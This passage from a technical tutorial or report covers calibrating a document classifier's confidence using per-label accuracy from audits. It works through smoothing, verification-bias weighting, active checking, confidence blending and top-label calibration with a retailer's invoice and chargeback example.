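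With enough labels, one can estimate the spread from the data, which is called empirical Bayes. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used it to estimate the accuracy of language models on narrow topics. Each estimate is a weighted average of the topic's own results and a prediction from the other topics. The topic's own results get more weight if there are many of them or if the predictions fit badly. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with plain averages. The intervals were about 20% narrower, though some of the nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy closer to 90% of the time. The method helped little on topics with plenty of questions, and plain averages did better on one set of text-generation tasks.

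Those datasets had from 40 to more than 200 groups, and the groups were topics, not predicted labels. Three labels are too few to show much about the spread between labels. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that how much to smooth is still an open practical question in this literature. Smoothing lowers variance but adds some bias, so the paper says it has to be judged by its total error.

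### When the checked items are not typical

The audit in May sampled documents regardless of their confidence. Before that, the clerk saw only documents with confidence below 0.90, so a history built from those verdicts contains no answers at or above that level. The fee invoices, at 0.97, would therefore have no effect on the accuracy it records for "chargeback".

A mixture of both kinds of check can also mislead. Take "credit note", with 300 predictions over a year. The classifier gave 100 of them low confidence, and the clerk checked all of these and found 50 right. It gave the other 200 high confidence, and a random audit of 20 found 14 right. Adding everything up gives 64 right out of 120, or 0.53. But each audited high-confidence document stands for ten, while each low-confidence one stands only for itself. Weighting each verdict by one over its chance of a check gives

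$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 14 \times 10}{100 \times 1 + 20 \times 10} = \frac{190}{300} = 0.63$$

This estimate is right for credit-note predictions as a whole, but not for deciding whether to accept a confident one. The clerk reads the low-confidence documents anyway, so what matters is the accuracy on the other 200, which is 14/20 = 0.70. Here the confident predictions are more accurate than those in the pooled history, but with another kind of error they could just as easily be less accurate.

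With only 20 checks, the 95% Wilson interval for the 0.70 accuracy runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Smoothing with $\kappa = 20$ and $m = 0.90$ would raise the estimate to 0.80, but half the weight in that estimate would come from the 20 imaginary checks that $\kappa$ adds.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the verdicts establish on their own from what the random draw adds. Without the audit, anything from none to all of the 200 confident credit notes could be right, so the overall accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.17 and 0.83. The 20 audited verdicts narrow this only to between 0.21 and 0.81, because the other 180 documents remain unchecked. The estimate of 0.63 is defensible because the 20 were drawn at random. If the clerk had picked them, say because they looked odd, there would be no reason to think that the other 180 were similar.

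Choi and colleagues also tested how to divide the checks between confidence levels. They took a language model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of them correct, and simulated audits of 200 answers. When every confidence level got the same number of checks, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. When each level got checks in proportion to its size, the typical error fell to 2.5 points, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 points from a simple random sample. The model's stated confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, since it only defines the groups. But the test was of overall accuracy, on data that had not shifted. A retailer that worries about confident chargebacks has good reason to check more of them than a proportional share.

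Medical researchers have long known the same problem, which they call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, a simulation study, gives the example of prostate-cancer screening. Men usually get a biopsy only if their blood level of a protein, PSA, is above some threshold, so doctors have little information about cancer in the men below it. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, cite a breast-imaging test given to 900 women, of whom only 88 had a biopsy. Their corrections weight each verified patient by one over the chance of verification, as in the credit-note example, and in simulations they bring the estimates close to the true values. All such corrections need some verified patients in every group, because a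 zero chance of verification would make the weight one divided by zero.

If checks depend only on the predicted label, each label's accuracy needs no weighting, because every prediction with that label has the same chance of being checked. The May audit checked 20% of chargebacks and 10% of invoices, and its accuracy estimates of 0.60 for chargebacks and 0.97 for invoices are still fair. Only figures that combine the labels need weights. Pooling the 440 verdicts without weights gives 93.6%, while the weighted overall accuracy is 95.2%. Choosing items by confidence, or by anything else correlated with being right, would bias a label's own accuracy estimate.

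A second model can supply the verdicts, but its errors can distort the recorded accuracy. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers. On a set of questions with images, one of the better judges accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. Such a judge would accept about 67% of chargeback predictions if 60% were right. Correcting for this requires knowing the two acceptance rates, and measuring them also takes human verdicts. Even under favourable assumptions, this approach needed fewer human verdicts than direct checking for only 6 of 56 pairings of models on the text questions, and for none on the questions with images.

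### Clinicians' reversals as a source of confidence

The published work most similar to the retailer's log comes from cancer research. Patients go through a series of drug combinations, which researchers group into successive stages of treatment called lines of therapy. Whether a change of drugs starts a new line depends on why the doctor made it, and the records often omit the reason. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether each change started a new line for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already settled all 780 changes of treatment, so the researchers could replay the review with different ways of choosing which patients to check.

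Their method ignores the model's own confidence and uses only the clinicians' verdicts on similar decisions. It groups the changes into patterns, according to whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated. If clinicians have judged $n_g$ changes in a pattern and called $a_g$ of them new lines, the pattern's rate is

$$r_g = \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2}$$

If the model says "new line", the starting guess $\pi$ for its chance of being wrong is $1 - r_g$, and if it says "same line", the guess is $r_g$. Then the method counts how many checked calls of that kind in that pattern the clinicians reversed, $e$ out of $n$, and updates the guess with $\kappa = 4$:

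$$\hat p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{e + \kappa\pi}{n + \kappa}$$

This is the same Beta-binomial estimate, applied to errors. Suppose that clinicians have judged ten changes in a pattern and called nine of them new lines, so $r_g = 10/12 = 0.83$. The model had predicted "new line" eight times, and clinicians reversed one of these. It had predicted "same line" twice, and they reversed both. The next "new line" then has an estimated chance of error of (1 + 4 × 0.17)/12 = 0.14, and the next "same line" has one of (2 + 4 × 0.83)/6 = 0.89. The prior is better than the retailer's because it uses what the right answer usually is in such cases, not just the model's general accuracy. The confidence for a patient is the product of the confidences of all the patient's calls, which treats the calls as independent. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, and their verdicts update the counts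 and go into the model's instructions as precedents.

The approach suits the data because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of change. The model made 56 errors before it saw any precedents. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all changes but accounted for only 3 errors, while changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% and accounted for 19. For one repeated two-drug combination, 8 of 17 predictions were wrong. The model's stated confidence didn't reflect this pattern, since it rated 96% of its predictions at least 8 out of 10.

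Oni and colleagues ran each strategy on 100 random subsets of 100 patients, with seven reviews per round, and measured how much review it took before at most 5% of the patients still had an uncorrected error:

| Way of choosing patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Clinicians' past reversals | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (perfect knowledge) | 29.8% |

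For patients not yet reviewed, the history-based confidence had an ECE of 0.058 and a Brier score of 0.093, compared with 0.278 and 0.195 for the stated confidence.

The figure of 44.6% makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the team knows when the true error has reached 5%. A real team would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically reached 5% after 56% of the patients. The true error was by then about 2%, so the estimate errs on the safe side, but waiting for it loses a good part of the saving. With stated confidence, the estimate reached 5% only after 84% of the patients, so the method still has an advantage. The subsets also overlap heavily, since each holds 100 of the same 136 patients, so agreement among them is little evidence that the results would hold for other hospitals or diseases.

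For the retailer, the study is good evidence that a record of past verdicts on similar decisions can reveal errors that a model's confidence doesn't. It doesn't test blending, because the score doesn't use the stated confidence. It also doesn't test a change in the data, because nothing about the patients changed midway. The clinicians always review the least supported cases, with no random audit, so the history over-represents difficult patients. This may be why low-confidence predictions were right more often than expected.

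### Choosing what to check next

If the retailer can make another 100 checks, it has to decide how to divide them among the labels. Ji, Logan and colleagues studied this problem in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (2021), using image and text classifiers whose inner workings the user can't see. They kept a Beta distribution for the accuracy of each predicted label, starting from a weak guess that counted only as much as two checks.

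In one version, the starting guess for each label's accuracy was the classifier's own average confidence in that label, which takes almost no extra computation. On 20 News, a set of posts to 20 online discussion groups, using this guess instead of 0.5 for every label cut the typical error of the estimated accuracies from 23.9 to 12.3 percentage points with two checks per label, and from 10.4 to 8.7 with ten. So raw confidence, even when poorly calibrated, is a useful substitute for missing history. The data in this test had not shifted, though, and for the retailer's chargebacks the same method would start the estimate at 0.95.

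To choose the next check, Ji and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a method for balancing what one knows against what one has yet to find out. If the aim is to find the least accurate label, it works like this:

1. Draw one random accuracy from each label's current distribution.
2. Take the label with the lowest draw, and check a random prediction of that label.
3. Update the label's distribution with the verdict, and start again.

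After the May audit, the draws for "chargeback" would mostly fall between 0.58 and 0.81 and those for "invoice" between 0.95 and 0.98, so nearly every further check would go to "chargeback". A label with only three or four checks is also checked sometimes, because its distribution is wide and occasionally produces a low draw.

On 20 News, random checking needed verdicts on 54% of the 7,500 test posts to identify the worst label reliably, while this method needed 17%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the figures were 97% and 9%. On an easy dataset where the classifier was 99% accurate, the method did slightly worse than random checking. Even 17% of the 20 News posts is about 1,300 verdicts, because it is hard to identify the worst of 20 similar labels. The retailer needs far fewer, since 40 checks were enough to show that the accuracy of "chargeback" was far below 0.95.

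If the aim is to estimate every label's accuracy well, the best number of checks for a label is proportional to $\sqrt{p\,a(1-a)}$, where $p$ is the label's share of predictions and $a$ is its accuracy. With the retailer's estimates, about 36 of the next 100 checks should go to "chargeback", although fewer than 5 in 100 predictions have that label. For this aim, choosing checks adaptively added little to the gain from better starting guesses.

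Later work has applied the idea to language models, mostly to estimate one overall score from fewer checked answers. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a smaller model to choose which answers to check. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to free-text answers from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

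Ji and colleagues assume that each label's accuracy stays the same while the checks accumulate, and they leave shifting data to future work. That assumption is risky for the retailer. After 388 right answers out of 400, Thompson sampling would almost never choose "invoice" for checking again, and the log would still show 0.967 if a new kind of document began appearing under that label. Auditing every label at a small fixed rate, however good its record, prevents this and keeps every chance of a check above zero, as the weighting requires.

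## Blending raw confidence with label accuracy

After the May audit the retailer has two numbers for every new document. The raw confidence $c$ concerns this document, and the label accuracy $a$ concerns past documents with the same predicted label. The blended confidence $b$ is a weighted average of the two:

$$b = \lambda c + (1-\lambda)a$$

The raw weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the raw confidence, and at $\lambda = 0$ every prediction gets its label's past accuracy as its confidence. Nobody appears to have published a proposal or test of exactly this blend, but much of its behavior follows from simple algebra, and researchers have tested several similar methods.

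With $\lambda = 0.5$ and May's estimates of 0.70 for "chargeback" and 0.967 for "invoice", a chargeback prediction at 0.97 falls to 0.835 and goes to the clerk. An invoice prediction at 0.97 falls only to 0.968, so the retailer still accepts it.

The 0.70 is already a weighted average of the audit result and the starting guess, and blending then averages it with the raw confidence. In the first average, the starting guess has a third of the weight after 40 checks and less than 5% after 400. In the second, the raw weight sets how far to believe the classifier about this document, given the label's record, and it stays at half however many checks are made. For chargebacks, both averages raise the number, from 0.60 in the audit to 0.70 after smoothing and 0.835 after blending.

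### What happens within a label

Let $\bar c$ be the average raw confidence of a label's predictions. Averaging the formula over all of them gives the overconfidence that remains:

$$\bar b - a = \lambda(\bar c - a)$$

Chargeback predictions had an average raw confidence of 0.95 in May. If the accuracy estimate of 0.70 is right, blending with $\lambda = 0.5$ shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.125. If the estimate $\hat a$ differs from the true accuracy $a$, the blend adds $(1-\lambda)(\hat a - a)$ to the gap. For example, if the true accuracy is 0.60, as in the raw audit result, the average blended confidence is still 0.825, and the gap is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.225.

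For the decision to accept or review, this may not matter, because a chargeback only has to fall below 0.90. Requiring a blended confidence of at least $t$ is the same as requiring

$$c \ge \frac{t - (1-\lambda)a}{\lambda}$$

The raw confidence needed for acceptance is 0.833 for invoices and 1.10 for chargebacks. No prediction can reach 1.10, so all 200 chargebacks a month go to the clerk. For deciding whether to accept or review a prediction, the blend is therefore an indirect way of giving each label its own review threshold.

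When $\lambda$ is above zero, the blend never changes the order of two predictions with the same label, because blended confidence increases linearly with raw confidence within each label. It can change the order of predictions with different labels. Here are the ten documents from the calibration example, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The second-to-last column shows the lower of the raw and blended confidences.

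| Document | Predicted label | Raw | Blended | Lower of the two | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.978 | yes |
| 2 | invoice | 0.98 | 0.973 | 0.973 | yes |
| 3 | chargeback | 0.97 | 0.835 | 0.835 | no |
| 4 | invoice | 0.96 | 0.963 | 0.960 | yes |
| 5 | invoice | 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.950 | yes |
| 6 | invoice | 0.88 | 0.923 | 0.880 | yes |
| 7 | chargeback | 0.86 | 0.780 | 0.780 | yes |
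| 8 | invoice | 0.84 | 0.903 | 0.840 | yes |
| 9 | invoice | 0.66 | 0.813 | 0.660 | yes |
| 10 | invoice | 0.64 | 0.803 | 0.640 | no |

Document 3 drops from third place to seventh. The retailer now accepts six documents, all of them right, where it used to accept five with one wrong. The AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.81. But document 7, a genuine chargeback, falls to last place, below a wrong invoice, because the blend lowers every chargeback whether or not it deserves it. (The table is invented and contains a confident wrong chargeback by design, so the improvement shows how the blend works and is no evidence that it works in practice.)

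### Invoices that escape review

Documents 6 and 8 show a side effect of blending. An invoice prediction with a raw confidence of 0.85 used to go to the clerk, but its blended confidence is 0.908, so the retailer now accepts it unread. The same happens to every invoice prediction with a raw confidence between 0.833 and 0.90.

Both invoices in the table happen to be labeled correctly, but there is little reason to count on this. The label accuracy of 0.967 comes mostly from invoices classified with high confidence, and it may be a poor guide to accuracy on the difficult ones. The clerk has read every invoice below 0.90, so the retailer can check in the log how often the ones between 0.83 and 0.90 were right. If that share is, say, 86%, the blend accepts a group of documents that the retailer knows to be below its own standard. Once the blend is in use, only the random audit covers that range,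 so the retailer would be slow to notice if accuracy there fell.

A simple fix is to take the lower of the raw and the blended confidence. The blend is below the raw confidence only when $c$ is greater than $a$, so the rule amounts to

$$b_{\text{low}} = c - (1-\lambda)\max(c - a,\ 0)$$

The invoice stays at 0.85, and the chargeback still falls from 0.97 to 0.835. Any document that passes after the change would also have passed before it, so at worst the clerk loses some time.

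Taking the lower of the raw confidence and the blend biases the result downward. Suppose that half of a label's predictions have a raw confidence of 0.99 and half have 0.89, and that both figures are exactly right, so that $a$ is 0.94. The ordinary blend gives 0.965 and 0.915, which still average 0.94. Taking the lower value gives 0.965 and 0.89, which average 0.9275, so a perfectly calibrated label becomes underconfident by about one point. If the classifier is already underconfident on a label, the rule raises none of its confidences and lowers the highest ones further. The rule is reasonable for deciding which documents to send to review, but it gives a poor estimate of the chance that a label is right.

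On the ten documents, the lower of raw confidence and label accuracy has a better Brier score (0.132) than the blend (0.145) or the raw confidence alone (0.153). Nearly all of the difference between the lower value and the blend comes from document 10, which was wrongly labelled an invoice and whose confidence the blend raises from 0.64 to 0.80. With a few more correctly labelled invoices at low confidence, the blend would score better.

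### Averaging when the raw confidence was right

In the example with 0.99 and 0.89, the ordinary blend is correct on average, but it gives 0.965 to predictions that are right 99% of the time and 0.915 to predictions that are right 89% of the time. When the raw confidence is calibrated within a label, the blend puts each prediction's confidence too close to the label's average.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove more generally that if two forecasts differ and each is calibrated, no weighted average of them with positive weights is calibrated. The average is always overdispersed, which roughly means it spreads probability too evenly over the possible outcomes. Label accuracy is a calibrated but crude forecast if the retailer estimates it correctly. So if the raw confidence is also calibrated, blending the two can only make its calibration worse.

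The same theorem may explain why averaging is still so popular among forecasters. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the forecasts people combine are often overconfident, so the extra spread from averaging helps correct them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of such work, adds that the loss of sharpness grows as the forecasts disagree more. The retailer's only reason to blend $c$ and $a$ is that they disagree. Blending helps with "chargeback", where the classifier is overconfident, but does some harm to "invoice", where its confidence was already roughly right.

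### Choosing the raw weight

So far $\lambda = 0.5$ has been an arbitrary choice. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), forecasters usually estimate such a weight from past forecasts and outcomes, but sometimes set it to 0.5.

To estimate it, one can look for the weight with the lowest Brier score. With $y$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error of the blend for a single label is

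$$b - y = \lambda(c - a) - (y - a)$$

Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\text{Brier} = \lambda^2\left[\text{Var}(c) + (\bar c - a)^2\right] - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y, c) + a(1-a)$$

The middle term is a plain covariance because $y - a$ averages zero. This is a parabola in $\lambda$, and its lowest point is at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, c)}{\text{Var}(c) + (\bar c - a)^2}$$

The weight on raw confidence should be high for a label whose right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, and low for a label whose average confidence is far from its accuracy. If the calculated weight is negative, the best permitted weight is 0, and if it is above 1, the best permitted weight is 1.

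Suppose the processor's invoices have been listing more disputes since May, and the average raw confidence of chargeback predictions has risen to 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The accuracy of these predictions is 0.70, and the correlation between confidence and correctness is only 0.11. The covariance is 0.11 × 0.02 × √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.0010, and the denominator is 0.0004 + 0.0729 = 0.0733, so the best weight on raw confidence is about 0.01. For invoice predictions, assume an average confidence of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.97, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.3. The covariance is 0.0031 and the denominator is 0.0040, so the best weight is 0.77.

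| Raw weight λ | Brier score, chargeback | Brier score, invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2100 | 0.0290 |
| 0.41 | 0.2215 | 0.0273 |
| 0.50 | 0.2273 | 0.0270 |
| 0.77 | 0.2519 | 0.0267 |
| 1.00 | 0.2813 | 0.0270 |

The chargeback result hardly depends on the correlation, which 40 checks could not measure with any precision. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the best weight to only 0.06, because the large gap dominates the denominator. The invoice result is much less certain. A correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.51, and 0.4 gives the maximum of 1. The Brier score barely changes over that range, so it gives the retailer little help in choosing a weight. The clerk would notice the difference, though, because the raw confidence an invoice needs to pass rises from 0.83 at a weight of 0.5 to 0.88 at 0.77 and 0.90 at 1.

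It is odd that the best weight for chargebacks throws away nearly all the information in the raw confidence, which does carry a little. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, use a decomposition that helps here:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{Var}(y) - \text{sharpness} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Sharpness is how much the true accuracy varies between groups of predictions with different confidence. A correction preserves sharpness if it maps different confidences to different values, because it can then be reversed. Within a label, the blend does this for every weight above zero. Choosing a weight of 0.01 rather than 0.77 therefore doesn't change how well the confidences sort the chargebacks, only how far they are from the true accuracy.

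They end up far from the truth because $\lambda$ has two jobs, as one can see by rewriting the blend:

$$b = a + \lambda(\bar c - a) + \lambda(c - \bar c)$$

The second term is the leftover overconfidence, and the third is the information about this particular document. The blend can't remove the overconfidence without also losing that information, but leaving out the second term would remove only the overconfidence. The average $\bar c$ is easy to compute because the log has a raw confidence for every prediction, checked or not. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and May's average of 0.95, the chargeback with a raw confidence of 0.97 would get 0.71. The side effect on invoices would remain, though, since the invoice with a raw confidence of 0.85 would get 0.917.

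### One weight or one for each label

If the retailer wants a single weight for all labels, it can add up the numerators and denominators over all predictions. With 4,000 invoices and 200 chargebacks this gives

$$\lambda = \frac{4000 \times 0.00307 + 200 \times 0.00101}{4000 \times 0.0040 + 200 \times 0.0733} = 0.41$$

This shared weight gives about 70% of the improvement in the overall Brier score that separate weights would give. Perversely, though, the retailer would read fewer doubtful invoices because its chargebacks are unreliable. Chargebacks are fewer than 5% of the predictions but contribute almost half of the denominator, which lowers the weight for invoices from 0.77 to 0.41. As a result, an invoice now passes at a raw confidence of 0.80.

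Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a worse failure with a shared temperature. They tested Laya, a model that picks one of several options for a text such as a support ticket, on 1,065 items, and grouped the questions by type and number of options. On questions with eleven or more options, its average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy 0.722, much like the retailer's chargebacks. On questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 0.633 and its accuracy 0.687. These errors partly cancel, so the overall ECE was only 0.073. A single temperature fitted to all the items raised it to 0.173, because the first group needed flatter probabilities and the second sharper ones. A separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

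A shared raw weight can't cause quite this error, because the formula still uses each group's own accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first group's average would fall to 0.835 and the second's would rise to 0.660, which halves both gaps. So the retailer can start with one weight if it has few verdicts, provided it keeps a separate accuracy for each label.

Khan and Misri also looked at how many items the model could answer without help if about 10% of those answers may be wrong:

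| Method | Share answered | Share of those wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence, one threshold | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| A temperature for each group, one threshold | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Original confidence, a threshold for each group | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Nearly all the benefit came from treating the groups separately, and correcting the confidence added almost nothing. This is the best available reason to doubt that the retailer needs a blend. If it uses the number only to decide whether to accept or review a prediction, it could set a threshold for each label and skip choosing $\lambda$. The evidence is limited because the groups are kinds of question, not predicted labels, and a language model wrote both the items and their correct answers. The separate temperatures also did less well on a set of items that Khan and Misri had left out when fitting them. Averaged over the groups, ECE fell from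 0.143 to 0.099 in that test, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the sets.

One practical advantage of a blend over separate thresholds is that it automatically adjusts a label's effective threshold when a new audit changes the label's measured accuracy. Because it uses smoothed accuracy estimates, it also sets a sensible threshold for labels with few checks.

### Blending in log-odds

The odds of an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, and one can average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities:

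$$\log\frac{b}{1-b} = \lambda\log\frac{c}{1-c} + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This formula treats the step from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the chance of an error, as larger than the step from 0.70 to 0.71, whereas the ordinary blend treats the two steps as equal. The formula belongs to a family that Gneiting and Ranjan call generalized linear pools. The weights in these pools need not add up to 1, and a larger sum can correct some of the underconfidence that averaging causes. Another remedy they study, the beta-transformed linear pool, stretches the ordinary average with a curve fitted to past outcomes.

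Blending log-odds is a bad choice for the retailer's problem, though. The chargeback at 0.97 has log-odds of 3.48, and an accuracy of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Their average is 2.16, which is a confidence of 0.897, only just below the threshold. Any chargeback prediction above 0.972 would pass. A fee invoice with six mentions of "chargeback" has a raw confidence of 0.999, which blends to 0.980. The log-odds of $c$ grow without limit as $c$ approaches 1, so a high enough raw confidence can push the blend past the threshold however low the label's past accuracy is. The ordinary blend can't exceed $\lambda + (1-\lambda)a$, which is 0.85 for chargebacks. It also changes much less when the raw confidence rises from 0.97 to 0.999, which helps when errors come with very high confidence.

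Blending in log-odds would make more sense if very high confidences were reliable. It also worsens the side effect on invoices, since the invoice at 0.85 rises to 0.928.

### Scaling by a ratio, and other relatives

The closest published relative of the blend multiplies where the blend adds. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, deals with a program that puts the same question to several language models and has to decide how much weight each answer deserves. For each model, and for low, middle and high confidence separately, MARGIN keeps a running average of accuracy and one of stated confidence. It multiplies each new confidence by the first divided by the second, and where it has seen few answers it shrinks this ratio towards the model's overall one. Applied to the retailer's labels, the basic idea would be

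$$b = c \times \frac{a}{\bar c}$$

The average of this is exactly $a$, so no gap remains. With $\lambda = 0.5$ for the two blends, and May's average confidence of 0.95 for both labels, the three formulas compare as follows:

| Prediction | Blend | Log-odds blend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback at 0.97 | 0.835 | 0.897 | 0.715 |
| Chargeback at 0.999 | 0.850 | 0.980 | 0.736 |
| Invoice at 0.97 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.987 |
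| Invoice at 0.85 | 0.908 | 0.928 | 0.865 |

With the ratio, all four decisions come out as the retailer would want, and no $\lambda$ is needed. The ratio can exceed 1 when a label's accuracy is higher than its confidence, and it then has to be capped at 1.

Armstrong tested MARGIN after sudden changes in the tasks. In one test, nine models moved from short programming exercises to much harder ones, with a verdict on every answer. On the harder exercises, the ECE was 66.8% for the raw confidence and 13.0% for MARGIN. One rival method ignored the raw confidence and used the model's accuracy over its last 200 answers, and its ECE was 43.5%. This method is like the blend with $\lambda = 0$, except that it keeps one record per model instead of one per label. Another rival multiplied the raw confidence by a ratio from the same 200 answers and had a similar ECE of 41.4%.

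Those two results suggest that the formula mattered less than how quickly the method discounted old answers. At its usual setting, MARGIN's averages reflect roughly the last 25 answers in each confidence range. When Armstrong increased that to about 200, its ECE rose to 47%. Armstrong doesn't claim to have isolated the cause, and MARGIN's advantage disappeared in tests where the data didn't change. When the methods started on the hard exercises with no history, four of the five other methods had a lower ECE than MARGIN. For the retailer, keeping $a$ up to date probably matters more than carefully tuning $\lambda$.

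Two other methods are less closely related. Ensemble temperature scaling, described in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), averages the raw probabilities, a temperature-scaled version of them, and a constant equal to one divided by the number of labels. The constant is the same for every label, so the method can't learn that chargebacks are the problem. The second method trains a model to learn the combination from past verdicts. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) does this for an accounting system, and the resulting score predicts bookkeepers' corrections much better than raw confidence does.

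### A fixed-weight score at a history journal

Scores with weights that somebody chose by hand are already in use, at least in prototypes. Guérard, Almasi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History*, present a tool for journal editors. It looks up passages in a submitted paper that bear on a reviewer's comment, and a language model judges whether they support the comment. The tool then shows a confidence:

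$$\text{Confidence} = 0.15R + 0.25M + 0.45E + 0.15S$$

Here $R$ is how well the passages match the comment, $M$ is the model's rating of how strongly they support it, $E$ is how specifically they address it, and $S$ is how much of the paper they cover. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the total does too and looks like a probability.

Guérard and colleagues describe the score as "heuristic" and "not a universal measure of truth", and say that the weights still need testing. The score averaged 0.84 when the model judged a comment supported and 0.46 when it judged a comment unsupported. Since "unsupported" may be the right verdict, the score measures support for the comment, not the chance that the model judged it correctly. Editors fully agreed with 56 of the model's 80 judgments, but the paper doesn't break this down by score, so we can't tell how often a judgment with a score of 0.8 is right.

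The retailer's blend is better justified, because both its ingredients estimate the chance that a label is right. But the retailer still needs to check the result against verdicts before anyone reads it as a percentage. The blended score of 0.835 is a good enough reason to send a document to the clerk. It would be wrong to tell the clerk that the document has an 83.5% chance of being a chargeback, because the retailer's own estimate for such documents is about 70%.

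## Comparing the blend with other corrections and testing it on later data

A clerk who sees "chargeback, 0.70" on a document will assume that about 70% of documents marked this way are chargebacks. Ordinary calibration doesn't promise that, because it pools all the labels that share a confidence. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, propose a stricter property, top-label calibration, which has to hold for every predicted label $\ell$ separately:

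$$P(\text{the prediction is correct} \mid \text{predicted label} = \ell,\ c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ and } p$$

In their example, half of the patients get the prediction "disease 1" and half get "disease 2", all with a confidence of 0.6. The "disease 1" predictions are right 20% of the time, and the "disease 2" predictions are always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, which matches the confidence, so the ordinary ECE is zero even though the confidence is wrong by 0.4 for every patient. Top-label ECE measures the gap within each predicted label before averaging, so it is 0.4.

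A 50-layer network that sorted photographs into ten classes had a milder form of the same problem. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy nearly equaled the average confidence. But of these predictions, those for one class were right about 20% of the time and those for another about 90%. Across the four networks that Gupta and Ramdas tested, top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

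The retailer's overall figures for May hide a gap in this way. The average confidence is 0.95 for both labels, but the estimated accuracy is 0.967 for invoices and 0.70 for chargebacks. Over all 4,200 predictions, the estimated accuracy is 0.954, only 0.004 above the average confidence. The gap is 0.017 for invoices and 0.25 for chargebacks, and the weighted average of these two gaps is 0.028, seven times the overall gap.

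Label accuracy alone ($\lambda = 0$) is top-label calibrated if the retailer has estimated it correctly, but it gives every chargeback the same confidence. The blend preserves the chargebacks' ranking but closes only part of the calibration gap. Other corrections can do better at both ranking and calibration if there are enough verdicts.

### Binning within each label

Histogram binning replaces a confidence with the share of past predictions at similar confidence that proved right. Gupta and Ramdas apply it within each predicted label:

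1. Sort the checked predictions by predicted label, and choose a number $k$ of checks per bin.
2. Give a label with $n$ checks $n/k$ bins, rounded down, so that each bin holds about $k$ predictions with neighbouring confidences.
3. Record the share of right answers in each bin.
4. Give each new prediction the share recorded for its label and confidence.

With $k = 50$, the retailer's 400 invoice checks make eight bins, but the 40 chargeback checks are too few for one. After another month there are 80 chargeback checks, enough for a single bin. Histogram binning then gives every chargeback the label's overall accuracy, so label accuracy is the same as histogram binning with one bin.

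The method comes with a guarantee. If every label has at least $k$ checks, then, apart from a negligible term for breaking ties,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top-label ECE}] \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}}$$

This bound is 0.10 for 50 checks per bin and 0.058 for 150, the ends of the range that Gupta and Ramdas recommend. It holds for any classifier because a bin's share is an average of $k$ yes-or-no verdicts, so its standard error can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt{k}$.

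The guarantee assumes that the checked predictions and the later ones come from the same distribution. In March, 95% of chargeback predictions were right, so a bin fitted that month would have returned 0.95. In April, 76% were right, so the bin's error would have been 0.19. A million checks in March would not have reduced this error, because they would only have made the estimate of March's accuracy more precise.

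Bins with too few checks worsen calibration even without a shift. On the ten-class photographs, binning within labels lowered top-label ECE from 0.023–0.029 to 0.018–0.021. On a 100-class set, it raised ECE from 0.10–0.13 to 0.13–0.15. That set had 5,000 checked images, or about 50 per class, so with 15 bins per label a typical bin held three or four. Setting a fixed number of checks per bin avoids this problem. In a test of this method on types of forest cover, the most common type was about 100 times as common as the rarest, which had 183 checks and got a single bin. Calibration was fairly even across the labels, whereas using 50 bins for every label made it worse for the rare ones.

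### Splitting the verdicts by label, or pooling them

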